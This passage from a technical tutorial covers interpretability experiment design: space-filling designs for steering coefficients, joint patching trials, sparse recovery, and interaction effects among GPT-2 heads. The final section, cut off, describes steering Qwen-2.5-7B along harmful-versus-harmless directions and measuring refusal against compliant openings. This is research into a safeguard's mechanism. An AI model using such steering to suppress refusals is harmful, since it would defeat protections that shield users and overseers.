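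The lowest score also needs rechecking, because it may be low by chance. If an explanation has a true IIA of 0.95 everywhere and the researcher tests 20 pairs in each of 24 strata, there is an 85% chance that at least one stratum will score 0.85 or lower. Running new pairs in the worst strata separates chance results from real failures, and any stratum that still scores low is a good place to start a deliberate search for prompts that break the explanation.

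## Spreading a first batch of interventions over the range

Each group of prompts still needs its own steering coefficients. The researcher has no results yet to suggest which values matter, so a sensible first batch leaves no large part of the permitted range untested. Statisticians call this a space-filling design and have compared many ways to build one. The comparisons cited here used engineering simulators and artificial test functions, not language model activations. The same designs can be used for any set of coefficients with known ranges, but their rankings may not hold for language models.

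The two-coefficient example is small enough to compare designs by hand. Its explanation fails only in the corner triangle where a + b exceeds 1.5. The largest error is 1.5 and the mean error is 0.0625. Suppose the researcher can do only nine runs.

### Random draws and grids

Nine independent uniform draws all miss the triangle with probability 0.875⁹, or 30%. The average error over the nine draws is an unbiased estimate of the mean error, but its standard error is 0.069, which is larger than the mean itself. With random draws, the usual confidence formulas apply and the researcher can stop after any number of runs. But because the draws are independent, some land very close together while large gaps remain.

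A grid removes the clumps by spacing the points evenly. If we cut each axis into three equal parts and test the centre of each cell, the levels on each axis are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. At (5/6, 5/6), which lies in the triangle, the explanation predicts 1.67 but the network outputs 1.17, an error of 0.5.

The drawback of the grid is that its nine runs test only three values of a. If the output depended on a alone, six of the nine runs would repeat earlier results exactly. The researcher would also miss a failure that occurred only for a between 0.55 and 0.8, because that range lies between two columns of the grid.

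### Latin hypercubes

A Latin hypercube gives every run its own value on every axis. McKay, Beckman and Conover introduced it in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (1979, reprinted 2000). For n runs, the researcher cuts each axis into n equal intervals, uses each interval exactly once, and pairs the intervals of different axes at random. In symbols, run i has the coordinate

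x_ij = (l_ij − u_ij) / n

on axis j, where l_1j, …, l_nj is a random ordering of the numbers 1 to n. The offset u_ij is either a random number between 0 and 1 or always 0.5, which puts the point at the middle of its interval. Nine runs then test nine values of a and nine of b.

McKay and colleagues tried the method on a simulation of a burst water pipe with four uncertain inputs, repeating a batch of 16 runs 50 times. The standard deviation of the estimated mean pressure was about a quarter of what random sampling gave, so random sampling would need about 16 times as many runs to be as precise.

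The proof that a Latin hypercube does at least as well as random draws covers only monotonic outputs, where raising any one input either never lowers the output or never raises it. In the two-coefficient example, the error is monotonic because it never falls as a or b rises. Its estimated mean has a standard error of 0.052 with a nine-run Latin hypercube, compared with 0.069 for random draws. The network's output isn't monotonic, because when b is 1 it rises until a reaches 0.5 and then falls, so the proof doesn't cover estimates of its mean.

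The random pairing can miss the triangle completely. For example, if level i of a is paired with level 10 − i of b, all nine points lie on the falling diagonal, where a + b = 1, even though the design covers each axis perfectly. This exact pairing is rare, but 75,000 of the 362,880 possible pairings (21%) put no point in the triangle, which is only modestly better than the 30% for random draws.

### Choosing points by distance

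Two distances describe how well a design with points x₁, …, x_n covers a range Ω:

fill distance: h = max over x in Ω of (min over i of ‖x − x_i‖)

minimum separation: s = min over i ≠ j of ‖x_i − x_j‖

The fill distance, h, is the radius of the largest gap. A design will detect any failure that covers everything within h of some point in the range. The triangle contains every point of the square within 0.354 of (1, 1), so any design with a fill distance below 0.354 has at least one point in the triangle. Given a limit on how fast the error can change, the fill distance also bounds errors at untested points, as the section on confidence bounds explains.

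In 1990, Johnson, Moore and Ylvisaker proposed minimax designs, which make h as small as possible, and maximin designs, which make s as large as possible. Deng, Kang and Lin find minimax more appealing in their 2025 review of the field, *Design of Experiments for Emulations*, because the worst error of a common type of emulator shrinks with h. Separation also matters if the emulator assumes the function is smoother than it really is. However, minimax designs are much harder to compute, since measuring h requires searching the whole range for the spot farthest from any design point, while measuring s only requires comparing pairs of points.

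Maximin designs push points to the boundary. The best-separated nine points in a square form a grid with levels 0, 0.5 and 1. This grid includes (1, 1), where the error is largest, at 1.5. But the corner gets the same weight as the centre, so the mean error over the grid is 0.167, more than twice the true value. In many dimensions, maximin designs of moderate size often put every point in a corner, so each coefficient takes only two values. Steered activations are also least typical at the ends of their ranges, so such a design would mostly test unusual activations.

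A common compromise, proposed by Morris and Mitchell, is to search only among Latin hypercubes for a design with a large separation between points. *Optimized and regularly repeated lattice-based Latin hypercube designs for large-scale computer experiments* (He, Gong and Li, 2025) describes the usual algorithm, which starts from a random Latin hypercube and repeatedly swaps two values in one column. The algorithm keeps swaps that improve the criterion and occasionally accepts one that worsens it, so that the search doesn't stop at the first local optimum.

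For nine runs, one solution pairs level i of a with the level of b given by the last digit of 3i, so b takes the levels 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4 and 7. No other pairing gives a larger minimum separation. The last point, at (0.94, 0.72), lies in the triangle and has an error of 0.5.

| Nine-run design | Values per axis | Minimum separation | Fill distance | Largest error found | Estimated mean error |
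|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grid of cell centres | 3 | 0.333 | 0.236 | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| grid including the edges | 3 | 0.500 | 0.354 | 1.5 | 0.167 |
| Latin hypercube on the falling diagonal | 9 | 0.157 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| Latin hypercube chosen for distance | 9 | 0.351 | 0.293 | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| true value | | | | 1.5 | 0.0625 |

The grid of cell centres has the smallest gaps, within about 2% of the smallest possible with nine points. The Latin hypercube chosen for distance has slightly larger gaps but includes three times as many values of each coefficient, so it is usually the better choice when the researcher doesn't know which coefficients matter.

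### Covering every pair of coefficients

With ten coefficients, the output may depend strongly on only two or three. A design can be well spread in ten dimensions but badly clumped in the two that matter. Joseph, Gul and Ba (2015), in *Maximum projection designs for computer experiments*, address this with a criterion that takes every subset of the coefficients into account. A maximum-projection (MaxPro) design minimises

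ψ = (average over all pairs i < j of 1 / ∏_l (x_il − x_jl)²)^(1/d)

where d is the number of coefficients and the product runs over all of them. Because the distances are multiplied and not added, two points that share a value on a single axis make ψ infinite. Both grids in the table therefore score infinity. The diagonal Latin hypercube scores 39.5 and the one chosen for distance 17.0.

The criterion spreads points unevenly over the range. Vořechovský and Mašek (2026), in *Uniform maximum projection designs for computer experiments*, generated 10,000 MaxPro designs from random starting points and counted how often each part of the range received a point. The designs put too few points in the corners and too many in a layer near the boundary, and some regions never received a point. This matters for the running example because a failure that occurs only when two coefficients are both high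 lies in such a corner. Averages computed from these designs were also biased. When the output depended on only some of the coefficients, averages estimated from the original MaxPro designs were less accurate than those from unoptimised Latin hypercubes.

They fix this by measuring distance as if opposite edges of the range were joined. They replace the difference Δ on each axis with min(Δ, 1 − Δ), so 0.05 and 0.95 count as 0.1 apart. This treats all locations alike, so over many repetitions every region receives points in proportion to its size. The change removed the bias in their tests. Joseph and colleagues knew that their designs were uneven but considered this a minor problem, because they wanted to predict individual outputs rather than estimate averages. A researcher who plans to report a mean fidelity needs the corrected version or another unbiased design.

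Orthogonal arrays give a stricter guarantee for pairs of coefficients. In an orthogonal array of strength 2, each row is a run, and every pair of columns contains each combination of levels equally often. Replacing the levels with intervals, and spreading the points within each interval, gives a Latin hypercube that keeps this balance. With four levels and 64 runs, an array can cover up to 21 coefficients, and for every pair of them, exactly four runs land in each square of a 4 × 4 grid. The top right square, where both coefficients are at least 0.75, lies inside the failing triangle, so 64 runs are certain to reveal such a failure in any pair.

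Random draws do nearly as well if the failure is that large. All 64 draws would miss a given pair's triangle only 0.02% of the time, however many irrelevant coefficients there are. The difference is clearer for small failures. Ten coefficients form 45 pairs with 720 squares in total, and 64 random draws leave about 12 of them empty on average.

### Low-discrepancy sequences

The fill distance depends on the single largest gap. Discrepancy instead measures whether each region holds its fair share of the points. The most common version considers every box B(x) that stretches from the origin to a point x:

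D\* = max over x of | (share of the points in B(x)) − (volume of B(x)) |

The Koksma–Hlawka inequality connects this number to the error of an average. If μ is the true mean of a function f over the range and μ̂ is its average over the design, then

|μ − μ̂| ≤ V(f) · D\*

where V(f) measures how much f varies. Among the nine-run designs, D\* is 0.157 for the Latin hypercube chosen for distance and 0.306 for both the grid of cell centres and the diagonal Latin hypercube. A researcher who judged designs by discrepancy alone would therefore rate the grid, which finds the failure, and the diagonal, which misses it, as equally good.

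The bound is true but often too loose to be useful. For the error in the two-coefficient example, V(f) is 4.5, made up of 1.5 for the rise along each of the two far edges and 1.5 for the interaction. The bound for the better Latin hypercube is therefore 4.5 × 0.157, or 0.71, while its estimate actually differs from the true mean by 0.007. For a score that counts exact agreement, as IIA does, the bound sets no limit on the error, because the score jumps from 0 to 1 along the slanted edge of the triangle, which makes V(f) infinite.

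A low-discrepancy sequence is a fixed list of points whose discrepancy shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, compared with roughly 1/√n for random draws. The Halton sequence is the easiest to construct. To get the first coordinate of point i, write i in base 2, reverse the digits, and put them after a binary point. For example, 6 is 110 in base 2, so its first coordinate is 0.011, or 3/8. The second coordinate uses base 3, the third base 5, and so on through the primes. The eleventh point is the first to hit the triangle, with an error of only 0.05.

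The Sobol' sequence works in base 2 on every axis. In two dimensions, its first 16 points put exactly one point in each square of a 4 × 4 grid and one in each sixteenth of either axis, which combines the balance of a grid with that of a Latin hypercube. One point always falls in the square where both coefficients are at least 0.75, so a batch of 16 always includes a point in the triangle, whereas 16 random draws miss it 12% of the time.

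Both sequences are deterministic, so an unlucky match between their pattern and the network's behaviour would recur every time. Scrambling randomises the points while keeping the number in each square the same. For each axis, a coin toss decides whether to swap the lower and upper halves of the range, further coin tosses decide whether to swap the two quarters within each half, and so on. Each point is then equally likely to land anywhere in the range, which makes averages unbiased. The researcher can repeat the design with, say, ten independent scrambles and use the spread of the ten averages as a measure of error.

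Scrambling matters more in high dimensions. The ninth and tenth coordinates of the unscrambled Halton sequence use bases 23 and 29, so for the first 22 points they are i/23 and i/29, where i is the point's index. These pairs lie on a straight line, so the points would miss a failure that occurs when the ninth coefficient is high and the tenth is low.

Scrambled sequences can still be uneven in small batches. When Vořechovský and Mašek estimated extreme stresses in a simulated concrete beam, the randomised Halton sequence improved fastest as the number of runs grew, but its poor uniformity in small batches outweighed this until the batches were quite large. The corrected MaxPro designs were more accurate at batch sizes practical for an engineer. These designs also had lower errors than the Halton sequence in the pair's earlier tests, which estimated the average of a smooth function of two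 to five variables.

### The cost of more dimensions

A grid of cell centres with k levels on each of d axes has the fill distance

h = √d / (2k)

With three levels per axis in two dimensions, this gives the fill distance of 0.236 in the table. Reaching the same distance in ten dimensions takes seven levels per axis, which means 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) runs.

Better designs help but can't solve the problem. Balls of radius h around the tested points must cover the whole range, so their combined volume must be at least 1. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.236 has a volume of about 1.35 millionths, so any design needs at least 741,000 runs. By the same calculation, 100 runs always leave some point at least 0.57 from the nearest test, wherever the researcher places them.

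A first batch therefore doesn't fill a ten-dimensional space, but it can cover each coefficient finely and each pair fairly well, which is enough if the failure involves only one or two coefficients. No batch of 100 offers any assurance of finding a failure that requires all ten coefficients to be in the upper half of their ranges. The researcher can reduce the number of coefficients, assume that the outcome is smooth or depends on only a few of them, or accept a claim about averages.

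### How many runs to start with

A common rule is ten runs per input, so 100 runs for ten coefficients. Loeppky, Sacks and Welch (2009), in *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment*, examined when it works. They counted an emulator as useful if its typical error was below 10% of the range of the outputs. In their model, the correlation between the outputs at two points x and x′ is

exp(−Σ θ_j (x_j − x′_j)²)

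The sensitivity θ_j measures how quickly the output changes with input j. At θ_j = 10, the correlation halves over about a quarter of the range.

The total sensitivity, the sum of all the θ_j, mattered more than the number of inputs. In simulations with 5 to 20 inputs, ten runs per input were usually enough when the total was 10 or less. When it was 20 or more, they were mostly not enough unless a few inputs accounted for most of the sensitivity. Extra runs helped least where accuracy was worst. Doubling the batch roughly halved the error for easy functions, but a harder case with 15 inputs and a total of 20 needed seven or eight times as many runs to halve it.

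The rule is therefore best used to find out how hard the problem is. In a model of protein signalling with four inputs, 40 runs gave a typical error of 2.8% of the range, and 80 runs halved it. In a model of Arctic sea ice with 13 inputs, however, increasing the batch from 69 to 157 runs reduced one output's typical error only from 9.9% to 9.6%, and its largest error from 56% to 49%. Both batches met the 10% standard for typical error, so a worst-case claim would require checking the largest error separately. When a first batch gives poor accuracy, Loeppky and colleagues suggest reformulating the problem, which for steering could mean using narrower ranges or fewer directions.

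*Computer Experiments* (Harari, Bingham and colleagues, 2018) replaces the fixed rule with a calculation based on how rough the researcher expects the output to be. This seems to suit language models better, because roughness probably depends on which outcome is measured. A logit difference may change gradually with a steering coefficient, while the choice between answering and refusing can flip at a threshold.

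Neither approach is designed to find rare failures. By the earlier formula, 100 random draws have at least a 95% chance of catching a failure only if it covers about 3% of the range or more. The batch size should therefore be the larger of 10d and 3/p, where p is the share of the range covered by the smallest failure the researcher wants to catch.

The choice of design usually matters less than the number of runs. Deng and colleagues compared six designs on a simulated robot arm with 81, 162 and 256 runs. Maximin Latin hypercubes gave the worst predictions in small batches, and Latin hypercubes based on orthogonal arrays gave the worst in larger ones. No design was consistently best on four other functions with three to nine inputs.

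Computing time differed far more. With 300 points and nine inputs, choosing the best of 100 maximin Latin hypercubes took 74 minutes on a laptop, while a criterion based on the uniformity of each pair of inputs took about two minutes. With a small language model, the researcher may be able to do 100,000 runs, and then even checking a design becomes slow, because most criteria compare every pair of points. A method by He and colleagues restricts the search to lattices, in which each point is a fixed step from the previous one, wrapping around at the edges. All points then have the same pattern of neighbours, so distances need to be measured from only one of them. In their tests, the resulting designs gave the most accurate estimates of a mean for batches of 100 or more.

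A batch also has to cover the prompt groups from the previous section. Running a full design in each of 24 groups takes 24 times as many runs, and reusing one small design everywhere tests the same few coefficients each time. A sliced Latin hypercube avoids both problems. With ten runs per group, each group gets a ten-level Latin hypercube, and the 240 runs together form one with 240 levels. When there are too many combinations of template, name order and word frequency for this, an alternative is the marginally coupled design described by Deng and colleagues, which spreads the coefficients well within each template and within each name order, but not within every combination.

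### Matching the natural distribution

The designs so far treat all parts of the range as equally important, but a claim about ordinary text needs an average weighted by how often each combination of coefficients occurs naturally. The researcher can support both kinds of claim with one evenly spread batch by reweighting the results for the second. In the two-coefficient example, 12.5% of a uniform design falls in the triangle but only 1% of natural inputs do, so each run there gets a weight of 0.01/0.125, or 0.08. The mean error is 0.0625 over the uniform design and 0.005 after reweighting to natural inputs. Reweighting requires knowing how densely the design samples each region. Vořechovský and Mašek point out that this density is generally unknown for an optimised design, which is another reason to prefer designs that are uniform over repetitions.

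The alternative is to place the runs where natural activations are. Mak and Joseph (2025), in *Robust designs for Gaussian process emulation of computer experiments*, study support points, a small set of points chosen to represent a whole distribution. They minimise

(2/n) Σ_i E‖x_i − Y‖ − (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j ‖x_i − x_j‖

where Y is a random draw from the distribution. For steering, E can be the average over a large set of recorded projections. The first term is small when the chosen points lie close to the data, and the second subtracts more when they lie far from each other. For a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, a single support point sits at 0.5, and two sit at 0.25 and 0.75.

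Mak and Joseph prove a bound like the Koksma–Hlawka inequality, with the square root of a distance between distributions in place of the discrepancy. Their bound applies only to smooth functions, so again it doesn't cover a score that jumps between agreement and disagreement. They also show that for uniform distributions, support points are a compromise between minimax and maximin designs, but closer to minimax. A modified version, projected support points, also represents small subsets of the coefficients.

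Support points are usually activations that no prompt produced. The researcher can replace each one with the nearest recorded activation, or search only among recorded activations. Every run then uses values that occur together on real text, and the prompt that produced them can serve as a donor.

A batch that follows the natural distribution also has few runs on rare combinations. If 1% of natural inputs fall in the triangle, a set of 100 support points will have about one there, and a set of nine will probably have none. Splitting the batch in half is a reasonable precaution. One half follows the natural distribution and is used to estimate the average, and the other is spread evenly over the permitted region to look for failures.

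### Ranges that are not boxes

Most of these designs fill a box, but realistic limits on several correlated projections form an ellipse. With a correlation of 0.9, the ellipse covers only 34% of the smallest box around it. If we built a nine-point design for the box and discarded the points outside the ellipse, about three would remain, and they might not be well spread. In ten dimensions, a 400-point design would leave about one usable point.

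Using Mahalanobis distance throughout turns the ellipse into a ball. Without this step, the fill distance would give equal weight to moves of the same length along the ellipse's short and long axes.

Mak and Joseph (2018), in *Minimax and Minimax Projection Designs Using Clustering*, give an algorithm for minimax designs on any convex, bounded region, such as a ball or an ellipse. Their R package, *minimaxdesign*, also accepts user-defined constraints and calculates the fill distance of a finished design. For regions with holes or separate pieces, Deng and colleagues point to a method by Kang that changes one coordinate of one point at a time and checks the limits at each step.

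A simpler method works for any shape. The researcher collects many candidates inside the region, picks one, and repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from those already chosen. The resulting fill distance, measured over the candidates, is at most twice the smallest possible with the same number of points. The candidates can be random points in an ellipse or recorded activations. Recorded activations are safer when the natural region is curved, as with the circle of weekdays, because no candidate lies in the empty middle. The method tends to pick outliers early, including any mislabelled or garbled prompts, so the researcher should read the selected prompts before running them.

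## Changing several components at once

In the two-coefficient example, the failure appeared only when both coefficients were high, so no trial that raised just one from zero could reveal it. The same problem occurs on a larger scale with attention heads and other components. The effect of patching one head often depends on what the others contribute, so even patching every component one at a time can give a wrong picture of the network.

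### What single patches miss

Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small copies the right name to the output in the indirect-object task. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested this head on 1,000 prompts, each paired with a prompt containing three unrelated names. Inserting the head's normal output into the run with unrelated names raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than for any other head. Replacing the head's output in the normal run with its output from the unrelated-names run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranked it 12th among the heads. They call the gap of −2.28 an interaction effect because it measures how much the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. They prove that the interaction effect disappears if the later layers respond linearly.

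Backup heads are one source of such interactions. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the direct contribution of one known backup head in GPT-2 small rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the main name-copying heads are removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation between whole attention layers. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that this compensation restores about 70% of the lost contribution, so removing a layer that adds 1 to a logit would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

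Suppression can also hide a head's importance. Two "negative" heads in GPT-2 small make the model less likely to predict names that earlier heads have copied. Removing the copying heads leaves these two with less to suppress, which offsets part of the drop in performance. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the recovery on this task to the two negative heads.

Researchers disagree about whether "repair" is the right word. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the heads already oppose each other in the unmodified model. In tests by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, three of the heads usually listed as backups had about the same effect whether or not the name-copying heads were intact. On either view, patching one component at a time can't reveal how the heads depend on each other. The Sobol-style indices described earlier can't either if each trial changes only one component.

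The discrepancy is even clearer for groups of heads. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads push the model towards the right name when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong one when its outputs are replaced.

### Too many combinations to test

With one donor and a choice between patching and not patching each head, GPT-2 small has 2^144 combinations, or about 2 × 10^43. Restricting the test to pairs leaves 10,296, and triples add another 487,344. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the effect of patching a set of components C is

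effect(C) = Σ (single effects) + Σ (interaction of each subset of two or more)

The second sum has a term for every subset of C with two or more components, and measuring components one at a time cannot determine any of these terms.

Researchers therefore test a sample of the possible combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into components and tests them by removing random combinations and by searching for the combinations that cause the largest error. Researchers can also estimate the individual effects from a sample of combinations, as long as only a few effects are important.

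### Joint trials as equations

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) describes a general way to do this. Erramilli, the sole author, tested it mostly on small systems, but the paper covers the whole procedure from choosing trials to deciding whether the fitted map is good enough. A trial has four steps.

1. Choose a mask, a list of numbers that marks which of the n components to change. In the simplest case each entry is 0 or 1. The density ρ is the expected fraction of components that the mask changes.
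2. Divide the mask by a constant, so that masks changing many components don't automatically push harder. Call the result a.
3. Move the activation h along each component's direction by ε times its entry in a. The number ε is the step size. For a patch, the direction is the donor activation minus the base activation.
4. Measure the change in the output f, divide it by ε, and average over prompts.

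In symbols, with D for the matrix whose columns are the directions, the result is

y(a) = average over prompts of [f(h + εDa) − f(h)] / ε

If the components acted independently and in proportion to the push, a mask that changed only heads 2 and 5 would give a₂x₂ + a₅x₅, where x₂ and x₅ are the unknown effects. One such trial can't separate the two effects, but several trials with different masks can. Stacking the masks as the rows of a matrix A gives

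y = Ax + w

where w collects everything the additive prediction misses. Adding independent noise to a fixed set of equations would be the textbook case. Here the error depends on the masks, because each mask also determines how far the activation moves and how nonlinearly the network responds.

### Step size and density

Erramilli proves a bound on this error when x stands for the local effects, meaning the slopes at the unmodified activation:

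|w| ≤ (L/2) · ε · E‖Da‖² + τ/ε + ν

L limits how sharply the output curves, and E‖Da‖² is the average squared distance that a step of size 1 would move the activation. τ is the error in the measured change before the division by ε, for example from rounding. ν is the sampling error that remains after the division, whatever the step size.

A very large step misleads because it carries the activation to places where the slope has changed. A very small step misleads because the change in output shrinks towards the size of the measurement error, and dividing by ε magnifies that error. Writing κ² for the largest value of E‖Da‖² among the masks, the sum of the first two terms is smallest at

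ε\* = √(2τ / (Lκ²))

Suppose Lκ² is 0.08 and τ is 0.01. The best step is 0.5, where the two terms are 0.02 each, so the bound is 0.04. A step of 0.05 gives 0.002 + 0.2, and a step of 5 gives 0.2 + 0.002, so a step ten times too small or too large makes the bound about five times larger.

The formula is hard to use directly because nobody knows L for a language model. Erramilli didn't use it to choose the steps in the experiments. The formula also applies only when the target is the local slope. For a claim about full patches, a smaller step would give an accurate measurement of the wrong quantity, so the trials should use the step size that the claim covers.

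How density affects the error depends on the constant in step 2. If ten components have perpendicular directions of length 1 and each moves a full step, the squared distance is 10, and the curvature term is ten times as large as for one component. Dividing the mask by √10 keeps the total distance at 1, but each component then moves only 0.32 of a step, which makes its effect harder to detect.

### Recovering a few large effects

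Changing several components at once reduces the number of trials needed when most effects are close to zero. For example, if exactly one of seven heads has any effect, three trials are enough to find it. We number the heads in binary, from 001 to 111, and each trial changes the heads that have a 1 in a particular position. If the measured effects are 0.8, 0 and 0.8, then head 101, or head 5, has an effect of 0.8. Patching one head at a time could take seven trials. More generally, if k of n effects are large, the number of well-chosen trials needed grows roughly as k·log(n/k) instead of n. Signal processing researchers call this approach compressed sensing.

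Erramilli tested it on a small transformer trained on artificial token sequences. The map had 32 coordinates, one for each combination of layer and token position, which was few enough to patch each one and check the answer. The fitting method, orthogonal matching pursuit, repeatedly picks the coordinate that best explains the remaining variation, then refits the effects of all the coordinates chosen so far. With 12 joint trials, it selected four coordinates and explained 93.5% of the variance on held-out masks (an R² of 0.935). Ridge regression, which keeps all 32 coordinates, needed 32 trials to reach an R² of 0.933.

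The four largest coordinates accounted for 98.4% of the sum of squared effects, so this map suited the method unusually well. The figure of 12 also excludes the separate masks for choosing the number of coordinates and scoring the result, so the saving is modest on a map this small.

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to models with up to 14 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, they set random groups of heads to zero and measured accuracy on 100 maths problems for each group. They then ranked the heads with the lasso, a regression that sets most effects to exactly zero. With 100 random groups, removing the top five heads lowered accuracy by an average of 41 percentage points. Removing the top five heads found by knocking out each of the 1,024 individually lowered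 it by 48 points.

The results for individual heads were less reliable. On average, 100 masks recovered only one of the two heads that ranked highest in the single knockouts, and a third of the top five. The comparison also excludes the trials used for tuning. Bair and colleagues recommend trying nine combinations of mask count and density, with densities from 1% to 5% of heads, because dense masks damage the model too much to show what any one head contributes. Running all nine with fresh masks takes 1,800 trials, more than knocking out every head once.

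### Correcting a gradient map with a few trials

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each component alone by multiplying the gradient of the output with respect to that component's activation by the change the patch would make. One backward pass gives an estimate for every component, but the method treats the gradient as constant between the base activation and the donor activation.

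Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the main part of attribution patching's error is usually ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. They compute this term without constructing H, using about three times the compute of a gradient pass, and compare it with the original estimate. If the two are about equal in size, curvature could cancel the estimated effect or double it. Correcting for the term at five points along the path between the original and patched activations reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. These corrections apply to single patches, and measuring every pair of n components the same way would take on the order of n² calculations.

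Erramilli tried a simpler correction, multiplying the whole gradient map by a single gain that comes from a few joint trials at the intended step size. The test used the same small transformer, with three batches of sequences and three sets of masks. The table gives the R² on held-out masks, averaged over the nine combinations.

| Step size ε | Gradient map | One gain, 8 trials | One gain, 72 trials | Sparse recovery |
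|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.951 | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| 8 | 0.818 | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

At the larger step the output had begun to level off, so the gradient overestimated the changes. Scaling its predictions by a single gain reduced the unexplained variance from 18% to 4%, and fitting that gain on eight trials gave most of the reduction. The gain has to be refitted for each step size because the amount of levelling off changes.

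If one gain doesn't bring the held-out error within tolerance, the researcher can use more, such as separate gains for two groups of heads. Erramilli defines the calibration dimension as the smallest number of corrections needed to do this. Adding gains can't create an effect that appears only when two components change together, so an error that persists after several corrections is a reason to add pair terms.

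The choice of trials matters as much as their number. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) used 256 exact patches per layer on models with up to 32 billion parameters. It patched a small sample of components with large, medium and small estimated effects, and added the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. It used the remaining patches to check the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates. Using the median error of the components with the largest estimates instead increased the error in eight of nine settings, because those components weren't typical of the rest.

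Corrections learned on some prompts and applied to others reduced the error of average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but increased it by 52% on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues measured the components with the largest estimates on each calibration prompt, and they consider this selection a likely cause of the increase.

### How a pair stays hidden

Consider two components that can each do the whole job. Patching either one has no effect, and patching both lowers the output by 1.

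| Component 1 patched | Component 2 patched | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 |
| yes | yes | −1 |

Single patches give x₁ = x₂ = 0, and so does the gradient if the response is −a₁a₂. An additive map fitted to these results predicts no change when both are patched. The remedy is to add the product of the two mask entries as a further column in A:

y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₁a₂g

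A trial that patches both components now gives g = −1.

But adding the column doesn't help if the masks are badly chosen. Suppose every mask patches both components or neither. Then a₁, a₂ and a₁a₂ are equal in every trial, and the results fit "component 1 alone", "component 2 alone" and "the pair" equally well. Now add an irrelevant third component that the masks always patch together with component 2. The columns for the true pair (1, 2) and the false pair (1, 3) are identical, and repeating the same masks can't separate them. One new trial that patches components 1 and 3 but not 2 would separate them, because the expected change is zero for the true pair and −1 for the false pair.

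The number of columns grows quickly when pair effects are included, because GPT-2 small has 144 single-head effects and 10,296 pair effects. If each mask entry is +1 or −1 at random, the columns are uncorrelated on average, but real designs have few rows and often change only a few components at a time. With 100 masks at a density of 2%, a given pair of heads has only about a 4% chance of changing together in at least one mask. Sparse masks are therefore suitable for finding the effects of single heads but almost useless for finding those of pairs. The researcher should check the columns for near-duplicates before running the trials.

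### A planted test of pair terms

Erramilli built an artificial system with 64 components and four nonzero terms: two single effects, a pair whose components had no individual effects, and a pair that imitated redundancy. With every possible pair included, the map had 2,080 columns.

With 256 nearly noise-free trials, sparse recovery with pair columns predicted held-out masks almost perfectly at the larger step size. Every method without pair columns had an R² below 0.5, including gradient maps with one or several gains. With pair columns, 64 trials were enough to find the right pairs and reach an R² of 0.95 at a step size of 5, and 72 were enough at a step size of 8. Testing each pair separately would have taken 2,016 trials. With gradients, 12 and 24 measurements of curvature along chosen directions achieved the same results, because the four-term map was sparse enough to avoid needing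 on the order of n² measurements.

Noise interfered less with finding a pair than with predicting its effect. At the smaller step size, the method still identified the pairs when the noise was five times the highest level at which it also predicted well. In another test, an irrelevant component followed the same pattern as a real one in the training masks, and ruling it out required separate masks.

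The fitted map had the right form because the planted response contained only single and pair effects. A real network's response may not have that form. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) assume less about the form in *ProxySPEX*, where they fit an ensemble of small decision trees to randomly masked trials. They used this method to choose which heads to keep in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three layers at a time. The pruned models answered more held-out history questions correctly than models pruned with an additive fit. But the method works best when the parts of a large interaction also have sizeable effects on their own, and the parts of a pure interaction have none.

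### Pair terms in GPT-2 small

For the indirect-object task, Erramilli used three groups of heads from earlier work: three primary name-copying heads, eight backups and two negative heads. The experiment replaced their outputs with averages over the same template and measured the logit difference.

On the original template, removing the primary heads lowered the difference by 0.463, and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350. Removing both lowered it by 1.869, more than the 0.813 expected if the effects added.

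The interaction between primary and negative heads was larger. Averaged over eight combinations of wording and name order, removing the negative heads raised the difference by 2.270, while removing the primary heads lowered it by 0.304. If these effects were additive, removing both groups would raise the difference by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136. With the primary heads gone, the negative heads had little left to suppress. The interactions ranked the same for every wording and name order, and also when heads were removed using zeros instead of averages.

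A separate experiment tested which interactions help predict new combinations. It used 240 masks on one template and counted the heads each mask removed from each group.

| Map | R² on held-out masks |
|---|---|
| no interactions | 0.752 |
| adding primary × backup | 0.774 |
| adding primary × negative | 0.887 |
| adding backup × negative | 0.754 |
| adding all three | 0.907 |

The primary–backup interaction was strong when both groups were removed entirely, but few masks come close to doing that, so adding the term improved the predictions only slightly. Pair terms also didn't fully explain the effect of removing all three groups. A three-way interaction of 0.32 remained when activations were replaced with averages, and 0.60 when they were replaced with zeros.

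### An additive map in Qwen-2.5-7B

The largest model in Erramilli's experiments, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, gave a different result. The intervention steered it along eight directions that separate harmful from harmless requests, one in each of eight layers. The outcome measure compared the log-probabilities of four refusal openings with those of four compliant openings. Erramilli fitted the maps at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, then tested them at 0.75 on 128 new combinations of coefficients and 224 new prompts.

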